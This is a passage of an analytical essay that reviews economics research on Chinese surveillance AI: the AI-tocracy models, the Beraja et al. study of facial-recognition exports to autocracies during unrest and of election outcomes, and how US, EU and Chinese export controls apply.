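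The Chinese studies compare firms under one regime, so they cannot show whether this benefit outweighs the damage autocracy does to innovation. Klarl, Karpa and colleagues (2023) model that trade-off in *Authoritarian Surveillance, Innovation and Growth*. In their model, surveillance makes researchers less creative but produces data that firms can use. They conclude that autocracy harms innovation on average, but that autocracies can beat democracies in data-heavy fields under some circumstances. This advantage is temporary because the two effects cancel out in the long run, leaving surveillance with no effect on how fast algorithms improve.

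In the model in *AI-tocracy dynamics* (Gomes, 2026), the outcome depends on how well the government extracts data from what people do. If it does this well, a deeply autocratic regime can coexist with fast progress in AI. Otherwise, more authoritarian rule goes with declining AI technology, lower output and lower welfare. These are numerical results, not estimates for any country. They suggest why AI-tocracy is possible but not inevitable, and the reason is more specific than the general risk of expropriation. A regime could leave its AI firms' property alone and still fail because its cameras and databases produce little that the firms can use. This could happen, for example, if opponents learn to coordinate in ways the software does not detect, as Anastasopoulos and Lian describe.

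The mechanism probably matters much less for language models than for facial recognition. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) suggests that China might lead in AI if large datasets matter most. Language models do need enormous datasets, but they learn mainly from text, which street video contains little of. Developers can get much of that text from the web without a police contract. The Chinese state may hold other useful text, such as court files and medical records, but the contract studies cover only firms that make facial recognition, so they cannot show whether developers of language models received such text or benefited from it. Venture capital is a more plausible link, since the 2024 study counts firms working on natural language processing as AI firms. But a government can provide money without watching its citizens, so such funding would not show that surveillance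 drives progress in language models.

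## Does trade in surveillance AI strengthen other autocracies, and should it be regulated?

Police contracts make Chinese AI firms more likely to export, so the Chinese state's purchases may help other governments control their citizens. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja and colleagues find that China sells more surveillance AI than any other country, that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy it from China, and that they tend to do so in years of unrest. The paper doesn't find that these purchases make a country less democratic, although summaries of it sometimes suggest this.

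The April 2025 version is a working paper. Kao (2025) reports in a CV from November 2025 that the *American Economic Review* has invited a resubmission.

### How the authors counted the deals

Customs statistics have no code for AI, so the researchers had to build their own record of the trade. They began with the 1,300 sources cited in a 2019 report on AI surveillance by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Software extracted the seller, the buyer and the year, and research assistants checked the results. Only 313 of the sources described an international deal.

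The researchers then searched the websites and news coverage of every firm in the Carnegie report, which raised the total to 1,377 deals. Because that report was about surveillance states, it might have left out less notorious firms, so they repeated the search for 2,878 companies listed in Capital IQ, a financial database. The final count is 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136.

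The count includes sales to private companies, because those companies often supply governments. Some deals have little obvious connection with watching citizens. For example, the German firm Bosch equipped the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao with security systems, and an Israeli supplier's "digital intelligence" helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets. The authors therefore repeat most of their tests on "smart city" deals, which are mainly urban surveillance systems bought by governments.

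Most of the evidence comes from company announcements, and a firm may keep quiet about an embarrassing customer. The authors reply that firms do announce such deals, and reproduce press releases about an American sale to Kuwait and a Chinese sale to Saudi Arabia, but two examples cannot show how many sales went unannounced. China's lead hardly changes when the authors drop the US from their comparison of China with the rest of the world. However, this check doesn't remove the possible bias from their direct comparison of Chinese and American customers. If American firms hide their sales to autocracies, their customers will look more democratic than they are.

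### China's lead

China had 250 export deals and the US had 215. Among the 100 largest economies the totals are closer, at 238 and 211, but China sold to 83 countries and the US to 57. China's share of all deals worldwide is only about 15%.

A large exporter sells a lot of most things, so the authors ask whether China has a comparative advantage, meaning that it does better in surveillance AI than its other exports would suggest. They compare AI with frontier technologies, which they identify from 16 categories in the United Nations trade data. The regression has this form:

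*whether country i sells technology s to country j = β₁ × (i is China) + β₂ × (s is AI) + β₃ × (i is China and s is AI) + controls + error*

The estimate of β₃ is 0.474. The chance of selling AI minus the chance of selling another frontier product is therefore 47 percentage points higher for China than for the rest of the world. The estimate is so high partly because most countries sell no surveillance AI. China's advantage over the US alone is 17 points, which is still statistically significant.

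The comparison also uses different records for different technologies. A single shipment in the customs data counts as a trade link for robots or turbines, while a link in AI requires an announced deal. The authors use the existence of a link as their main outcome because it should be more comparable than the amount of trade, and they get similar results with the amount.

### Who buys from China

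Mature democracies buy more surveillance AI than autocracies and weak democracies do, with an average of 18.2 deals per country against 8.5. They are richer and buy more of most technologies. China's deals are more often with autocracies and weak democracies than US deals are. In a 2024 Taipei Times article first published by Project Syndicate, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman report that about three-quarters of US deals are with mature democracies, compared with roughly half of China's.

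To test whether China sells more of everything to autocracies, or surveillance AI in particular, Yuchtman and his coauthors compare its AI exports with its other frontier exports. They estimate that China is 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a country that isn't a mature democracy than to one that is, after subtracting any such gap in its other frontier exports. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 42 points. China shows no such bias in any other frontier technology, and the estimate for US exports of AI is close to zero.

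Chinese aid does not appear to explain the bias, although a country with Chinese-built infrastructure may want compatible equipment. Countries that receive more Chinese aid are not noticeably more likely to import Chinese AI, and controlling for total aid leaves the bias at 22 points.

Poverty is harder to rule out as an explanation. Beraja and colleagues repeat the test with 167 other national characteristics in place of regime type. Countries with above-median income per head are 24 points less likely to import AI from China, relative to other frontier goods, and countries with above-median populations are 21 points more likely. Both differences are about as large as the one for regime type. They control for the total size of the economy but examine these characteristics one at a time, so the results cannot show how much regime type matters once income per head and population are accounted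 for. A government with many citizens and a small budget may choose a Chinese system because it is cheap, and Beraja and colleagues mention price as a possible reason.

### Buying in years of unrest

Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, which they would have little reason to do if they wanted it only for traffic or ordinary crime. In data that track each country over time, with fixed effects for country and year, the chance of importing it rises by 7 to 10 percentage points in a year when unrest rises by one standard deviation. The chance does not detectably increase two years before the unrest or in the two years after it.

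During unrest, mature democracies do not import more AI from China, and autocracies and weak democracies do not import more of China's other frontier goods. Their imports of Chinese weapons follow a similar pattern to their AI imports, but Chinese investment in their infrastructure does not. These differences make it less likely that Chinese companies are just doing more business of every kind in countries with unrest.

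The authors take the lack of an earlier increase in purchases as a sign that unrest causes them. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than in their study of Chinese police. They have no instrument for unrest, such as the weather, and with yearly data they cannot tell whether a deal signed in March came before or after that year's protests. Their baseline is the year before the unrest, so their only test for an earlier increase is the estimate for two years before the unrest.

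The measure of unrest is also broader here, covering 12 of the 20 main types of event in GDELT, including coercion and assault. The study of China used only protests, demands and threats. Two of the three sample headlines are about arrests, one of activists in Laos and one of Tibetan monks, so some of the "unrest" is the government's own repression. A regime that is cracking down may arrest activists and buy cameras in the same year without either causing the other.

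### Do the imports weaken democracy?

To measure changes in political institutions, the authors use a database of national elections that records, for example, whether the government harassed the opposition, whether riots followed and whether foreign monitors attended. They combine the answers into an index and compare its average around 2006 with its average in the last years of the data, around 2019.

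Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese AI during periods of high unrest had larger declines in the index. Each additional standard deviation of such imports is associated with a decline of 0.556 points (standard error 0.209). Mature democracies that imported Chinese AI showed no consistent decline.

Beraja and colleagues suggest that the imports and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of a regime's move towards greater control, and do not claim that the imports caused the decline. For example, a president who fears losing the next election might jail his main rival, turn away foreign monitors and order a facial-recognition system. The data would show imports alongside less fair elections, but the election would have been unfair even without the cameras. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) also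 notes that it is unclear which causes which. Project Syndicate's author page for Noam Yuchtman is less careful and summarises the 2024 article as concluding that China's exports "are eroding democratic institutions".

The association is strongest for whether elections were peaceful and whether monitors were present. The part of the index that covers fair competition, such as whether opposition candidates could run, shows no clear decline in this comparison, though it does in a separate test using yearly data. The result for peaceful elections partly reflects how the variables are defined, because the import measure includes only imports during high unrest and this part of the index includes riots and protests. Controlling for total unrest reduces that problem, and the estimate remains large. With smart city deals alone, the decline in the overall index is 0.206 with a standard error of 0.240,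 which is indistinguishable from zero. This complicates a causal interpretation, since those are the deals most clearly meant for public surveillance.

Among these countries, only 1 of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 light importers. The paper calls this suggestive and notes that the sample is small. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.19, so chance could easily produce such a gap. If two of those five light importers had been heavy importers instead, each group would have had three transitions.

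A causal effect is still possible. If facial recognition reduces protest in China, it may do so elsewhere. But the trade study does not test whether unrest falls after a country imports the technology.

### The authors' case for regulation

In the Brookings Institution memo *Exporting Autocracy via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2022) recommended that policymakers treat trade in AI like trade in weapons and dual-use technologies, which have both military and civilian uses. They also called for international standards on developing and trading AI. Their longer Brookings paper of January 2023 bases the argument on externalities, meaning harms that fall on people outside a transaction. It offers three models for regulation: controls on dual-use goods, rules against products made with child labour, and limits on pollution.

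These models lead to different policies. If the wrong lies in how the Chinese police collected the training data, as with child labour, a democracy could refuse to import the product, even for a shop or an airport, without needing China's cooperation. Under dual-use controls, the exporter's government checks who is buying and refuses a licence if the buyer is likely to misuse the product. For Chinese products, that means relying on the Chinese government. The comparison with pollution is the least helpful for enforcement, because a government has some reason to limit pollution that harms its own citizens, but the government importing surveillance AI often wants to use it against them.

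The 2024 article repeats the call for tighter regulation, but adds that facial recognition can benefit consumers and firms and that the rules need careful design. In *China is Exporting its AI Surveillance State*, a piece for the defence think tank RUSI, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman challenge the belief that trade makes countries more liberal. They write that China's growing ties with developing countries appear to be having the opposite effect. Given the evidence on elections, that conclusion is stronger than their data can support. But the case for regulation doesn't depend on it, because a state can reasonably refuse to supply a tool for identifying protesters even if the buyer's elections would have got worse anyway.

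### Would buyers find another supplier?

A ban that covers only one country's products would achieve little if buyers could get the same thing elsewhere. The authors' results for American suppliers suggest that they could (standard errors are in brackets):

| Estimate for autocracies and weak democracies | Chinese suppliers | US suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Bias towards selling them AI | 0.222 (0.103) | −0.015 (0.077) |
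| Increase in their AI imports per standard deviation of unrest | 0.097 (0.048) | 0.236 (0.139) |
| Change in the election index per standard deviation of AI imports during high unrest | −0.556 (0.209) | −0.671 (0.360) |

Only the first row shows a clear difference between China and the US. Beraja and colleagues write in the Taipei Times that "the data make clear" that these regimes import from China during unrest and not from the US. But the estimate for unrest is larger for the US than for China, though the units may differ, and the US estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a substantial one. Imports from the US, like those from China, are associated with declining elections, but the US estimate is again less precise. Beraja and colleagues conclude that regimes seeking more control can buy from different countries, even if they mostly turn to China.

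Autocracies and weak democracies signed an average of 8.5 deals each, about 2.2 with China and 0.8 with the US, so nearly two-thirds were with other suppliers. Germany was the second-largest exporter of smart city systems, with 124 deals compared with China's 158. The international standards that Yuchtman and his coauthors call for therefore make more sense than a restriction aimed at China alone.

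Voluntary bans by companies do not seem to have shaped the trade much. Three of the 23 US firms in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google, have announced limits on whom they will sell to, starting with Microsoft in 2018. When the analysis includes only earlier deals, China's bias towards autocracies and weak democracies is 17 points and the US bias towards mature democracies is 23 points, so the difference between the two countries came before the bans. This check needs some caution because its estimates for China match, to three decimal places, those in another check that uses only the Carnegie deals, and one of the two tables may contain a copying error.

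Regulators also have to decide which sales to stop. The same police department may use one system to find a missing child, a thief or the organiser of a strike. A ban on the product would block a lot of ordinary policing, while a licence that depends on the buyer would allow sales to countries where courts can restrain the police. Yuchtman and his co-authors found no link between imports of Chinese AI and worse elections in mature democracies, which supports looking at the buyer. They did not measure privacy, which could suffer in any country.

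### Do existing export rules cover facial recognition?

The United States has acted against Chinese surveillance firms, but mostly not against their exports. In 2019 the Commerce Department put several of them, including Hikvision, SenseTime and Yitu, on its Entity List because of their role in repression in Xinjiang. American companies need a licence to supply a listed firm with covered technology. The requirement can make it harder for the firm to get chips or software, but does not directly stop it from selling finished systems to other governments.

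A US proposal from July 2024 is closer to what Yuchtman and his coauthors have in mind. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed two new controls specifically on facial recognition, and limits on the support Americans can give to certain foreign security services. According to Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes New Rule on Facial Recognition Systems* (2024), the controls would apply to systems designed for mass surveillance and scanning crowds. They would cover equipment and software, and the National Law Review describes the type of licence requirement as strict. A final rule could differ. The bureau also called the controls "unilateral", so they would not bind suppliers in other countries.

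The European Union's export rules cover some facial recognition, but it is unclear how much. The Dual-Use Regulation controls the export of certain listed products, and a catch-all provision covers unlisted "cyber-surveillance items" that a buyer may use for internal repression or serious human rights violations. The definition of these items, as quoted by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, requires that they be "specially designed" for covert surveillance. Street cameras are often in plain view, so a supplier could argue that they are not covert.

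The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2024/2659* (2024) gives exporters guidance on the catch-all. It names facial recognition among the unlisted products that need particular vigilance, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Cyber-Surveillance Exporters*. The accounting firm RSM says that a system that searches stored video to identify people in a crowd without their knowledge may meet the definition. So the test can depend on whether people know that software is identifying them, even if they can see the camera. But the law firm Hughes Hubbard points out that the guidelines are not legally binding on exporters.

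In comments that appear to concern a draft, CDT, a digital rights group, criticised the requirement that the software be designed for covert surveillance. It also warned that an exporter could accept a government's assurance of a legitimate purpose and treat any risk as theoretical. CDT wanted the guidelines to give more weight to a country's overall record. That would better match the evidence from the trade study, in which the type of regime and the timing of the purchase are more informative than the product.

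China's own controls would matter most for Chinese exports, and its catalogue of restricted export technologies has included some AI since 2020. But the Chinese government buys facial recognition to control unrest at home, so its licensing officials have little reason to refuse a foreign government that wants it for the same purpose.
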